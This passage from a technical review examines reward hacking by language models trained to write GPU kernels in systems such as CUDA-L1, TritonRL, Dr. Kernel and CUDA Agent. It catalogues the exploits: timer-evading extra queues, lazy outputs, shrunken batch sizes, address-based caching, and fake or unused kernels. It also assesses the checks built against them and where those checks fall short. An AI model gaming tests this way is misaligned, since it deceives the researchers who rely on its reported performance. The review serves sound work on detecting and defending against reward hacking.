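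Before the correction, Li and colleagues had offered a technical explanation for the false speedups. On a task with one three-dimensional convolution, they tested all eight combinations of three techniques the model had used: an extra queue, automatic choice of the convolution algorithm, and the less precise TF32 mode. The measured speedup was at least 124 whenever the extra queue was used and 1.0 otherwise. They concluded that the extra queue removed thousands of pauses in which the GPU waited for the CPU, and they praised the model for finding a bottleneck that human programmers would overlook.

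The result cannot have held up after the timer was corrected, because the highest corrected speedup for any task on the A100 is 120. There is also no obvious reason why a single convolution would involve thousands of pauses. The experiment correctly identified which technique changed the measurement, but it could not show whether the program had become faster, because all eight numbers came from the same flawed timer.

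The correction affected the most complex tasks most.

| KernelBench level | Mean speedup first reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single operations) | 12.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 (short sequences) | 6.39 | 3.55 |
| 3 (complete networks) | 50.8 | 2.96 |

Li and colleagues had taken the 50.8 as a sign that the method worked especially well on complex computations. The median over all tasks fell much less, from 1.81 to 1.42, because a median gives no extra weight to extreme readings such as 449, the highest of the original results.

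### Delayed, reduced and cached work

Besides moving work to another queue, a program can keep it outside the timed interval by delaying it. The program returns an object that stands in for the output and calculates the values only when something reads them, which happens in the correctness test after the timer has stopped. Waiting for every queue to finish does not prevent this, because the GPU has not yet received the work. The harness has to require an ordinary array, with its values already computed, before it records the end time.

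The model also learned to change the task. Each KernelBench task fixes quantities such as the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) and the layer dimensions, and some generated programs reduced them. A program that processes 16 examples instead of 128 runs faster because it does an eighth of the work. Its output would normally have the wrong shape, so this can succeed only where the harness lets the generated code influence the sizes used in the test.

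Other programs cached their results by memory address. If a new input was stored at the same address as an old one, the program returned the old output without checking whether the values had changed. That output would be wrong for new values, whereas the cache in the Alibaba experiment returned the right answer for a repeated input. The program can still pass if the harness times it repeatedly on one input and tests correctness on inputs stored at other addresses.

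Li and colleagues responded to both tricks by adding rules to the training prompt against changing the task's parameters and against caching or reusing results. Similar rules had already failed to prevent the use of extra queues. A harness can enforce the two new rules in code. To keep the parameters fixed, it can supply the sizes and reject any output with the wrong shape. To prevent the reuse of results, it can write new numbers into the same memory before each timed run and then check that run's output.

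CUDA-L1 tests correctness on 1,000 random inputs, up from five in KernelBench. This catches more programs that fail on rare values, but it would not catch GPT-5.5's fake ReLU, because the inputs are all between 0 and 1 and so never negative.

### A checking model, a database and a limit on rewards

DeepReinforce reports attempted reward hacking in over 30% of the generated programs, so it added general defences in addition to the specific fixes. One uses a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, to examine the code for exploits. A suspiciously high speedup, such as more than 10 times on a simple operation, triggers further checks of the program's output, memory use and GPU activity.

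The checking model uses a database of more than 500 known hacks. For each new program, the system retrieves cases with similar code structure and performance. DeepReinforce says the database improved detection by 25%, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points.

The checker's "detection accuracy" is just over 60%. If that means it finds 60% of the hacks, and 30% of programs are hacks, then 12% of all programs are undetected hacks. A group of eight would contain at least one undetected hack about 64% of the time, assuming they occur independently. One may be enough to distort the update if its false speedup is large. The figure also doesn't show how often the checker rejects legitimate programs, which matters because unusual optimisations can look suspicious. Correcting the timer removes a class of false readings regardless of what the code looks like, so the checker is better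 suited to catching hacks that nobody yet knows how to measure.

The remaining defence limits the reward:

r_norm = (r − μ) / σ

r_smooth = clip(r_norm, −1.5, 1.5)

Here r is the speedup, and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards, updated every 100 iterations. The clip function clips values to the range −1.5 to 1.5.

DeepReinforce justifies the 1.5 as the maximum reasonable speedup, but the formula applies it after dividing by σ, so it limits the reward to 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If μ is 1.4 and σ is 0.8, the limit is a speedup of 2.6. If false readings push μ to 18 and σ to 50, the limit is a speedup of 93. The limit therefore becomes looser as hacking spreads, when a strict limit is most needed. A literal limit of 1.5 would give no further reward for most of the large gains the system was built to find. GRPO also rescales the clipped rewards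 within each group, so a single program at the limit can still dominate an update.

### The corrected results

The table gives results over all 250 tasks on the A100, with failed tasks counted as 0. The last column shows the number of tasks with a corrected speedup above 1.01.

| Method | Mean first reported | Corrected mean | Corrected median | Tasks sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, best of five attempts | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0 | 9 |
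| DeepSeek-V3 with scored examples, no training | 3.31 | 1.32 | 1.03 | 113 |
| After phase 1 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 50 |
| After phase 2 | 4.12 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 175 |
| All phases, plain GRPO | 11.4 | 2.41 | 1.33 | 207 |
| All phases, randomly chosen examples | 9.90 | 2.14 | 1.21 | 186 |
| All phases, examples chosen by speed | 17.7 | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 |

The first reported mean speedup is 1.1 times the corrected one for DeepSeek-V3 alone, 4.7 times for plain GRPO and 5.7 times for the full method. Optimising harder for measured speed seems to have inflated the results more, although the two sets of figures may not come from the same programs. The flaw also inflated results without any training for speed. For example, the mean after phase 2 included one measured speedup of 315, which alone added 1.26 to the mean.

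Real gains remain after the correction. Plain GRPO raised the median speedup from 1.09 to 1.33, and the contrastive prompt raised it to 1.42, so most of the typical improvement came from training on speed and less came from the examples. Randomly chosen examples did worse than none. Li and colleagues also tried a more elaborate selection method based on evolutionary search, which reached a mean of 3.21 and a median of 1.40, about the same as the bucket method.

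The gap between the means, 2.41 and 3.12, is less reliable than the gap between the medians because a few tasks strongly affect the mean. The 120-fold speedup comes from a task with a design mistake. The baseline performs a convolution and a normalisation, replaces every value above 0 with 0, and then limits the result to between 0 and 1, so the output is always zero. CUDA-L1's program skips the computation and returns an array of zeros that it prepared in advance. This is correct for the task as written, and a compiler could reasonably make the same optimisation, but the speedup has no practical use. Without this task, the mean of 3.12 falls to 2.65.

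Another featured program, a single line of PyTorch, is 64 times faster than its baseline on KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task. It skips the zeros, which is a real improvement in the algorithm. The mean speedup is about 2.40 when both tasks are excluded.

The team's third showcase is a 3.4-fold speedup of an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for sequences. The speedup comes mainly from CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a series of kernel launches and replays them with little overhead. The two programs printed in the post return different results, probably because someone copied the wrong baseline. None of the three showcase programs contains a newly written kernel. They would have failed under Kevin's rules because they leave the computation to PyTorch.

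Li and colleagues also list TF32 among the techniques the model uses. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much of an apparent speedup over the standard baseline can come from TF32.

The mean speedup over torch.compile was 2.77, a little lower than over ordinary PyTorch, but the median was higher, at 1.72. The compiled baseline can be slower than the ordinary one on small tasks. For a harder baseline, the team had Claude 4 write versions of the PyTorch programs that use CUDA Graphs, and 229 tasks gave a valid comparison. CUDA-L1's programs were more than 1% faster on 147 of these tasks (64%) and slower on at least a quarter. Their median speedup was 1.20.

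### Other GPUs and the same 250 tasks

The team then ran the programs written for the A100 on four other GPUs, again with ordinary PyTorch as the baseline.

| GPU | Mean speedup | Median | Tasks sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 |
| L40 | 3.13 | 1.31 | 215 |
| H100 | 3.85 | 1.32 | 218 |
| H20 | 2.38 | 1.34 | 226 |
| RTX 3090 | 2.51 | 1.18 | 201 |

The medians suggest that much of the gain carries over to the other GPUs, with some loss on each. The H100's mean of 3.85 in the table includes a single speedup of 368 and would be 2.39 without it, so the higher mean does not show that the programs suit the H100 better. The paper's abstract gives 2.39 for the H100, so it probably excludes that outlier.

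These tests run the same programs on new machines, so they don't show how the model handles new problems. Phase 1 trained the model on programs for all 250 KernelBench tasks, the later phases used the same benchmark, and the final evaluation used the same 250 tasks. Li and colleagues claim that the model extends its skills to unseen kernels, but they report no results on tasks kept out of training.

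The 3.12× speedup is therefore best read as the result of a long search for fast programs on 250 known tasks. The overlap between training and evaluation tasks does no harm to someone who needs those particular programs, since a fast, correct program is useful however the model found it. But the result offers little guidance on how well the model would handle a new PyTorch program. Kevin did markedly worse on unseen tasks than in an evaluation made up mostly of its training tasks.

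## TritonRL and Dr. Kernel: unused kernels and trivial speedups

None of CUDA-L1's three showcase programs contained a newly written kernel. A model can also avoid the work more subtly, by writing a kernel and never running it. TritonRL and Dr. Kernel, which train models to write Triton kernels, both try to prevent this. Dr. Kernel also tries to stop models from speeding up only the trivial parts of a task.

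The problem was already visible in AutoTriton, an 8-billion-parameter model from July 2025. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained an existing code model to imitate about 14,000 Triton examples, then trained it further with GRPO. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed its tests and contained "@triton.jit", the label that tells Triton to compile a function as a kernel. Any other program earned 0, and speed did not affect the reward.

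Reinforcement learning made the model omit the label more often, and the label check reversed most of that increase. On KernelBench Level 1, the model wrote 4 programs without the label after imitation training alone, 25 after reinforcement learning without the check, and 6 after reinforcement learning with it. But like Kevin's word bans, the check applies only to the text of the program. AutoTriton learned to add a fake kernel that the program never called and to do the computation in PyTorch. In other programs, it wrote a real kernel for a simple ReLU but used PyTorch for the computationally heavier convolution.

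Rewarding speed, as Li and colleagues suggest, would not be enough to stop the fake kernels. A program that leaves everything to PyTorch would still get a higher reward than a real but slower kernel, as happened in Kevin's early runs.

How often AutoTriton cheats depends on how cheating is defined. Dr. Kernel found cheating in about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 programs. TritonRL used a broader definition and found far more.

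### TritonRL: four layers of checks

In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write Triton kernels. They first had it imitate about 60,000 examples from a larger model, either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B, and then trained it further with a version of GRPO. They released the work in October 2025 and later published it at COLM, a language model conference. The figures below come from a February 2026 revision.

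A program has to pass four checks before it earns anything:

1. It contains a function labelled "@triton.jit".
2. A rule-based check of the code confirms that the program calls its kernel and doesn't rely on ready-made PyTorch modules.
3. A second language model, Qwen3-235B, reads the code and judges whether it cheats.
4. The program compiles and matches the PyTorch output on five random inputs.

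The first three checks decide whether the program is valid. The two rewards are then

R_correct = valid × correct

R_speedup = valid × min(speedup, 2)

where valid and correct are each 1 or 0, and speedup counts as 0 if the output is wrong.

Three of the five rules in the judge's prompt describe cheating: leaving core computation to PyTorch, running a kernel that does nothing useful, and omitting a necessary step, such as the mean and variance in a normalisation. The other two concern quality. They require the kernel to address a known performance bottleneck and use the GPU's parallelism efficiently, so an honest but naive kernel can fail them and earn 0, the same as a fake one. Woo and colleagues do not report how often the judge is wrong.

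### Separate rewards for the plan and the code

In TritonRL, the model plans how to optimise a program before writing it. The method rewards the plan for the program's speed and the code for its correctness, so that the code is not penalised for following a slow plan. Each advantage is the reward minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation, and the plan's part of the update has a weight of α = 0.1.

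Here is an example with four programs.

| Program | Plan reward | Plan advantage | Code reward | Code advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, speedup 2 | 2 | +1.375 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Correct, speedup 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Good plan, but a bug in the code | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fake kernel | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.5 |

The split helps with the second program, because training encourages its code while slightly discouraging its plan. But it does not help with the third, even though Woo and colleagues cite this kind of case, a good plan spoiled by an indexing error, as a reason for the split. Since the speed reward is 0 for any failed program, the good plan gets the same advantage as the fake kernel's plan. The low weight only reduces the effect of this mistake.

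The ablations suggest that the low weight matters more than the split. For each version, the table shows how many of the 100 Level 1 tasks it solved at least once in ten attempts, and on how many it beat PyTorch. At a weight of 1, the plan and the code count equally.

| Reward for the plan | Reward for the code | Plan's weight | Correct | Beats PyTorch | More than twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
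| Speed | Correctness | 0.1 | 78 | 36 | 13 |
| Speed | Correctness | 1 | 71 | 31 | 11 |
| Speed | Correctness | 0 | 72 | 32 | 12 |
| Speed | Speed | 0.1 | 78 | 33 | 13 |
| Speed | Speed | 1 | 65 | 33 | 15 |
| Correctness | Correctness | 1 | 70 | 35 | 12 |
| 90% correctness, 10% speed | Same mixture | 1 | 75 | 31 | 11 |

When the speed reward applied to the whole output, lowering the plan's weight from 1 to 0.1 raised the number of solved tasks from 65 to 78. Also giving the plan and the rest of the output separate rewards kept the total at 78, but the model beat PyTorch on three more tasks. With equal weights, the split version solved 71 tasks, fewer than the best weighting without a split.

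One possible reason is that the reasoning is usually much longer than the code, so with equal weights it can take up most of the update. A low weight on the reasoning leaves more of the update for the code, which is still difficult for an 8-billion-parameter model. Woo and colleagues instead propose that slower changes to the plans give the model time to learn to implement them. The results are compatible with either explanation. Woo and colleagues report one result for each setting, so differences of three or four tasks could be chance.

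### When leaving work to PyTorch counts as cheating

The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved within ten attempts, with and without the checks on what the kernel does.

| Model | Level 1, checked | Level 1, unchecked | Level 2, checked | Level 2, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 23 | 25 | 0 | 56 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 54 | 60 | 13 | 67 |
| The same model after TritonRL | 78 | 81 | 23 | 77 |
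| TritonRL with GPT-OSS examples and varied input shapes | 88 | 88 | 28 | 37 |
| AutoTriton | 57 | 87 | 1 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 | 63 | 73 | 14 | 65 |

Woo and colleagues take the gap of at most three points on Level 1 as evidence that TritonRL writes real kernels without shortcuts. But on Level 2, where tasks combine several operations, the version that learned from DeepSeek-R1 still took shortcuts, and its gap is 54 points. The version that learned from GPT-OSS has a much smaller gap, though most of that advantage came from imitation training alone.

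It is also debatable whether all of these programs cheat. The KernelBench prompt that Woo and colleagues print lets the model replace some operations and leave others unchanged, but the judge rejects programs that leave core computation to PyTorch. A model that follows the prompt can therefore fail a rule it wasn't given. TritonRL was trained with these rules, while Claude 3.7 and AutoTriton were not, so the checked results favour TritonRL.

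AutoTriton's Level 2 result depends heavily on the definition. Under TritonRL's rules, AutoTriton solved 1 of the 100 tasks in ten attempts and never beat PyTorch. Liu and colleagues reject only programs that run no Triton kernel, and they counted 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs as correct and faster than PyTorch. The two studies used different GPUs and sampled the programs differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

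Comparing two models trained from the same base model gives better evidence that the checks affect what a model learns. The base model wrote at least one valid program for 49% of Level 2 tasks before training, but only 11% after AutoTriton's training. When Woo and colleagues trained the same base model with their own method, the figure rose to 86%. The two methods also used different training examples, so the checks may not account for the whole difference. On Level 1, where leaving work to PyTorch is less of an issue, the two trained models solved similar shares of tasks, 61% and 57%.

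### Dr. Kernel: recording which kernels run

Dr. Kernel, which Liu and colleagues released in February 2026 and published at ICML, checks for unused kernels by running the program. Its harness, KernelGym, adds a recorder to the part of Triton that launches kernels. A program that launches no kernels counts as incorrect, even if its output is right.

One fake program exploited the difference between PyTorch's training and evaluation modes. It contained a normalisation kernel but never called it, and it skipped the real computation in training mode, which the harness used by default. KernelGym therefore runs each program in both modes and rejects it "if it executes no Triton kernel in either mode". If this means one launch in one mode is enough, a program could still skip the work in the other.

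To test the check, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without it, and used the check to evaluate both versions. The share of programs that beat PyTorch stopped rising after about 50 steps when the model was trained without the check, but kept rising for much longer when it was trained with it. In the main 14-billion-parameter run, cheating on Level 2 tasks fell from about 20% of programs to about 3%. On Level 1, the rate was 1.7%, compared with 10% for AutoTriton. These figures count only the cheating that the check can detect.

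A program can exploit the reward even if it launches a kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) describes six hacks observed at Makora, a company that trained GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. The paper's check, static reachability analysis, starts at the program's entry point and follows every name it finds to see if any leads to a kernel. The table shows which hacks each kind of check should catch, based on how the checks work.

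| Hack | Search for the label | Reachability analysis | Launch recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program calls PyTorch and has no kernel | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It defines a kernel but never calls it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| It calls the kernel only in a branch that never runs | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The kernel copies a finished PyTorch result | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The kernel adds 0 or multiplies by 1 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
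| The kernel runs, but the program ignores its output | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The launch recorder is the most reliable of the three for unused kernels, and it adds little work because the harness has to run the program anyway. But it doesn't show whether the kernel did anything useful. Makora therefore uses GPT-5 as a judge for programs that pass the reachability analysis, with a category for hacks nobody has described before.

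Liu and colleagues call TritonRL's judge imprecise and prefer checks based on execution. Their criticism is a good reason to use a recorder for whatever it can measure, but a recorder doesn't cover the last three rows of the table. Using both would be stronger than using either alone, and the judge would have fewer programs to read.

A program rejected before execution uses no GPU time. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a system for Huawei's Ascend chips that checks programs before running them and rejects any that bypass their Triton kernel. It times only those that pass every correctness test.

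### Comparing each attempt with the others

Dr. Kernel first imitates 8,000 sequences of five attempts by GPT-5. Then, for each training task, it writes 16 sequences of up to three attempts, with feedback after each one. An attempt earns

R = C × (1 + min(speedup, 3))

where C is the correctness gate. The cap of 3 limits the damage from a false timing. As in Kevin, an attempt also receives credit for those that follow it, but without a discount.

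Dr. Kernel compares first attempts only with other first attempts, second with second, and so on, which removes the advantage that Kevin's method gave to early attempts.

Liu and colleagues also change the average that they subtract. Ordinary GRPO includes the attempt itself in the group's average, so a rare success raises that average and reduces its own advantage. Their method, TRLOO (turn-level REINFORCE leave-one-out), averages only the other attempts. It applies RLOO, an existing method that the Alibaba team also used, separately to each turn. If one attempt out of 16 earns 2 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.875 with the ordinary average and 2 with TRLOO.

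The two advantages always differ by the same factor:

A_TRLOO = N / (N − 1) × (G_i − mean(G))

Here N is the number of valid attempts in the group and G_i is the reward for attempt i, including credit for later attempts. With 16 valid attempts, TRLOO makes every advantage in the group 6.7% larger and changes nothing else. Common optimisers largely cancel such a constant factor. TRLOO can matter more when groups differ in their number of valid attempts, because a group with only four gets a 33% increase.

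In the published curves, the GRPO run stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the TRLOO run kept improving. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change. It would be easier to explain if the GRPO run also divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, but the paper's formula omits this step. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* adopts TRLOO with four kernels per task, so the factor is always 4/3 when all four are valid.

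### A bonus for the share of GPU time

The launch recorder did not stop lazy optimisation. During training, the share of programs that beat PyTorch kept growing, but the share with a speedup of at least 1.2× levelled off after about 100 steps, so the later growth came from smaller speedups.

Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. The software that generates programs and the software that updates the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so the researchers discarded samples on which the two disagreed by more than about 0.1% per token on average. Training became steadier, but the share of programs with a speedup of 1.2 rose no higher than before.

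They then changed the reward. A profiler measures how long each operation runs on the GPU, which gives the profiling ratio:

PR = T_generated / T_total

T_generated is the time spent in the model's own kernels and T_total is the program's whole GPU time. The new reward is

R = C × (1 + min(speedup, 3) + PR)

A filter also removes most lazy samples from training. It keeps each sample with probability (PR − 0.3) / 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1, so programs with a PR of 30% or less are always dropped, those at 35% are kept half the time, and those at 40% or more are always kept. The paper does not explain how the filter treats failed programs, which have no useful PR to measure.

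The bonus is meant to distinguish between programs like these two. In the lazy program, the only new kernel did a simple summation and took 0.014% of the GPU time. In the other, the model combined most of the operations into its own kernels, which took 86.15% of the time. This second program still used PyTorch for a convolution. The model had tried to write convolutions in Triton during training but could not match Nvidia's cuDNN library, which PyTorch uses for them.

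#### Whether speed still dominates

The bonus can easily outweigh differences in speed between the model's programs, few of which reach even 1.5 times the speed of PyTorch. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term naturally dominates because the bonus can't exceed 1, and that the model therefore gains nothing by covering more of the program with inefficient code. But a correct program with no speedup and a share of 86% earns 1 + 1 + 0.86 = 2.86, while one that is 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch, with almost no time in its own kernels, earns only 2.5.

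A little algebra shows where the argument holds. Let T_0 be the PyTorch program's running time, T the new program's time, and B the part of T still spent in PyTorch. If both measurements use GPU time and the speedup is below the cap, a correct program earns

R = 1 + T_0 / T + (T − B) / T = 2 + (T_0 − B) / T

If the model keeps the same operations in PyTorch and makes its own kernel slower, T grows and the reward falls. So a model can't profit from slowing down a given kernel. It can't profit from adding useless work either. If PyTorch still does everything, B equals T_0 and the reward is exactly 2, however long the useless kernel runs. (The filter is easier to fool, because a useless kernel that runs long enough will pass it.)

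The problem arises when the model replaces an efficient PyTorch operation with a worse one. For example, a task might take 10 ms in PyTorch, with 6 ms spent on a convolution and 4 ms on several small operations.

| Program | Running time | Speedup | Share | Reward | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses the small operations and keeps PyTorch's convolution | 7 ms | 1.43 | 14% | 2.57 | Discarded |
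| Replaces everything, with a slower convolution | 9 ms | 1.11 | 100% | 3.11 | Kept |
| Replaces everything, with a very slow convolution | 17 ms | 0.59 | 100% | 2.59 | Kept |

The first program is the best for a user, yet it earns the lowest reward and is never used in the update. Even a program much slower than PyTorch scores slightly higher.

The share also falls when a kernel works well. If one operation takes a third of the original running time and the model's kernel reduces it to almost nothing, the program is 1.5 times as fast and the kernel's share is close to zero. The filter would treat this kernel like the trivial summation. A better measure would be the fraction of the *original* running time that the model's kernels replaced, (T_0 − B) / T_0, which does not shrink as a kernel gets faster. This measure would still reward replacing a good library routine, so it would need a smaller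 weight than Dr. Kernel gives its bonus.

The bonus and the filter seem to have helped. After Liu and colleagues added them, the share of programs with a speedup of at least 1.2x rose clearly in the published curves. A model that mainly wrote slow replacements would not have produced this rise. The correctness gate may have discouraged such replacements, because a Triton convolution is hard to write and a failed one gets no reward.

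### What remains against a stronger baseline

The table shows the percentage of programs for Level 2 tasks that were correct and reached each speedup, first over eager PyTorch and then over torch.compile. Most models had three attempts, and the figures are for the last one.

| Model | Beats eager | 1.2 times eager | Beats torch.compile | 1.2 times torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6 | 9.2 | – | – |
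| 8B model before reinforcement learning | 8.8 | 5.6 | – | – |
| Dr. Kernel 8B | 46.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Dr. Kernel 14B | 49.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 3.0 |

After reinforcement learning, 20.0% of the 8B model's programs ran at least 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch, up from 5.6%. The 14B model came close to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more attempts at test time, its share rose to 31.6%, or 47.8% when Liu and colleagues counted the best attempt in each sequence. They compare these figures with GPT-5's 28.6%, but GPT-5 had at most three attempts.

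Much of the gain disappears when the baseline is torch.compile. Of the 14B model's programs, 23.5% still run faster than the compiled code, but only 1.9% are at least 1.2 times as fast, and none reach 1.5 times. The main way to speed up Level 2 tasks is to fuse operations, which torch.compile does automatically. Many of the model's speedups therefore seem to be ones a user could get by adding one line of code. The same is true of GPT-5 and Claude, so the problem isn't specific to Dr. Kernel's training.

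Comparing programs with a stronger baseline than eager PyTorch is a good way to expose trivial optimisations. A program that replaces one simple operation may run 2% faster than eager PyTorch, but it will usually be slower than compiled code that fuses the whole sequence of operations.

Using the stronger baseline in the training reward has a limited effect. All the programs for a task share the same baseline, so a faster baseline lowers their speedups by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. It can still change the balance between speed and a fixed correctness bonus, and it matters more when the reward depends on passing speed milestones.

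Makora's reward did use torch.compile's default settings as its baseline. A correct program earned

R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 + speedup − 1.8)))

and a failed one earned 0. A program at half the compiler's speed earns 0.43, one that matches it earns 0.55, and one that is 1.5 times as fast earns 0.67. Going from a failure to a slow program is therefore worth almost twice as much as going from half the compiler's speed to 1.5 times its speed.

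The results fit these incentives. On an extended version of KernelBench with 264 tasks, training raised the share of GPT-5's programs that were correct from 43.7% to 77.0% with one attempt per task, but the share that beat the compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Among the correct programs, the proportion that beat it fell from 34% to 28%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the modest gain in speed partly to a reward that did not strongly favour speed and partly to the harder tasks that the trained model could solve.

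## CUDA Agent and CudaPerf: milestones and code structure as rewards

Two systems from 2026 use rewards that fall between Makora's weak reward for speed and an unlimited speedup reward. CUDA Agent, released in February, rewards programs for passing a few speed milestones. CudaPerf, released in July, rewards the logarithm of the speedup and adds a second reward for code that resembles fast GPU programs.

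### CUDA Agent's reward levels

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained ByteDance's Seed1.6, a model with 230 billion parameters, to work directly on files. The model profiles the PyTorch program, writes CUDA code, compiles it, runs the test and timing scripts, and revises its work for up to 150 turns. The result receives one of four rewards.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the correctness check | −1 |
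| Correct, but not more than 5% faster than eager PyTorch | 1 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than eager PyTorch | 2 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than both eager PyTorch and torch.compile | 3 |

Here "5% faster" means the program takes 5% less time than the baseline, which is a speedup of about 1.053. Suppose eager PyTorch takes 12 ms on a task and torch.compile takes 10 ms.

| Program | Speedup over torch.compile | Milestone reward |
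|---|---|---|
| Correct, 15 ms | 0.67 | 1 |
| Correct, 11 ms | 0.91 | 2 |
| Correct, 9.6 ms | 1.04 | 2 |
| Correct, 9.4 ms | 1.06 | 3 |
| Correct, 2 ms | 5 | 3 |

Cutting the runtime from 9.6 ms to 9.4 ms earns a full point, but a further cut to 2 ms earns nothing. Once a program has reached the top level, the reward does not encourage riskier, more ambitious rewrites.

In exchange, the milestones put easy and hard tasks on the same scale. On KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, CUDA Agent found the same shortcut as CUDA-L1, and its program ran 73 times faster than torch.compile. Another task multiplies the input by a large weight matrix and then adds up each row of the result. The model's program adds up the weights first, which gives the same answer with roughly 900 times less arithmetic, and ran 24 times faster than torch.compile. Few tasks contain such shortcuts, and on many of the others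 a 1.2-times speedup may take more skill.

The difference in scale matters more here than in most of the earlier systems because Dai and colleagues use PPO, which updates the model based on how far the reward is above or below a second network's prediction. If that network predicts a speedup of 1 on two tasks, a speedup of 73 on one exceeds the prediction by 72, and a speedup of 1.2 on the other by 0.2. GRPO would remove much of this gap by dividing by the spread of rewards within each task's group. With milestones, if the network predicts a reward of 2 on both tasks, each program exceeds the prediction by 1.

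The 5% margin also partly protects against timing noise. KernelBench timings vary by less than 5% from run to run, so a program that only ties with the baseline should rarely get credit for beating it. A program that is about 5% faster than the baseline can still meet or miss the margin by chance.

### Milestones compared with raw speedup

To test the milestones, Dai and colleagues trained another version whose reward was the speedup over torch.compile for a correct program and −1 for a failed one. The table shows results on all 250 KernelBench tasks. The first three numeric columns are percentages of tasks, and the last is the geometric mean over correct programs.

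| Model | Correct | Beats eager | Beats torch.compile | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 74.0 | 43.6 | 27.2 | 0.69 |
| CUDA Agent with speedup reward | 96.8 | 90.4 | 60.4 | 1.25 |
| CUDA Agent with milestones | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 2.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2 | 90.4 | 66.4 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 1.42 |

Correctness was nearly the same under the two rewards. Surprisingly, rewarding speedup directly produced a lower average speedup than rewarding milestones, even though the milestones give no extra credit for speedups beyond 1.053.

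This may be partly because the milestones aren't the model's only incentive. The model is also instructed to keep optimising after passing the 5% minimum and to aim for the best possible performance. The evaluation uses the fastest correct program from each session of up to 200 turns, so a failed late attempt doesn't lower the result. The methods that reliably beat torch.compile, such as fusing operations or simplifying the algebra, also often beat it by much more than 5%.

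The comparison tests milestones only against an unlimited speedup reward, the version most exposed to outliers. A capped speedup reward, like the ones in TritonRL and Dr. Kernel, or a logarithmic one might have worked as well as milestones. The result may also depend on PPO, for the reason above.

Training was fragile in other ways too. The team's first attempt collapsed after 17 steps, which they blame on how little CUDA code the original model had seen. They then added two stages before the main training: the model imitated its own successful sessions, and PPO's second network learned to predict rewards. Without the first stage, the share of programs that beat torch.compile was 49.8%, and without the second it was 50.9%, both measured just before training collapsed. The share also fell when the reward was changed, to 60.4%. Dai and colleagues give one result for each version and don't report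 whether training with the speedup reward was also unstable, so it is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from the incentive itself.

CUDA Agent beat torch.compile on 97% of Level 1 tasks, 100% of Level 2 tasks and 90% of Level 3 tasks. (The abstract gives 100%, 100% and 92%, but only the figures used here match the overall rate of 96.8%.) On Level 3, Claude Opus 4.5 beat torch.compile on 50% of tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 52%. Both used the same environment and tools as CUDA Agent, but neither had trained in that environment.

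Unlike CUDA-L1, CUDA Agent did not train on the tasks in its evaluation. Its 6,000 training tasks come from PyTorch and a related library, and the team removed any whose code was too similar to a KernelBench task. About 84% of the training tasks chain two PyTorch operations, which may help explain why the model did best on Level 2. CUDA Agent's averages are also less sensitive to outliers than CUDA-L1's because they are geometric means. The 73-fold speedup raises the overall average by less than 2%.

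### The safeguards and their gaps

Dai and colleagues list five measures against reward hacking. The gaps in the last column follow from how each measure works, and the paper does not report that the model exploited them.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions protect the test and timing scripts | Editing the harness | Changing settings that the harness shares with the program |
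| A check at run time blocks calls to torch.nn.functional | Leaving the work to PyTorch | PyTorch operations outside that module |
| The harness compares outputs on five random inputs | Ordinary mistakes | Programs that work only on inputs of that kind |
| The timer waits for the GPU, makes warm-up runs and averages repeated measurements | Unfinished work and random noise | A baseline that is slower than it should be |
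| The model has no web search | Copying a solution found online | Solutions it remembers from earlier training |

Blocking PyTorch calls while the program runs is more reliable than searching for banned words, as Kevin did, or instructing the model not to use PyTorch. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes agents that often submitted solutions made only of PyTorch calls. In one set-up, an instruction not to do so reduced the number of such solutions from 345 to 51. CUDA Agent's instructions ban PyTorch operations more broadly than its run-time check does, but they allow Nvidia's cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication and require its cuDNN library for convolutions, so the model, unlike Kevin, doesn't have to write its own convolutions.

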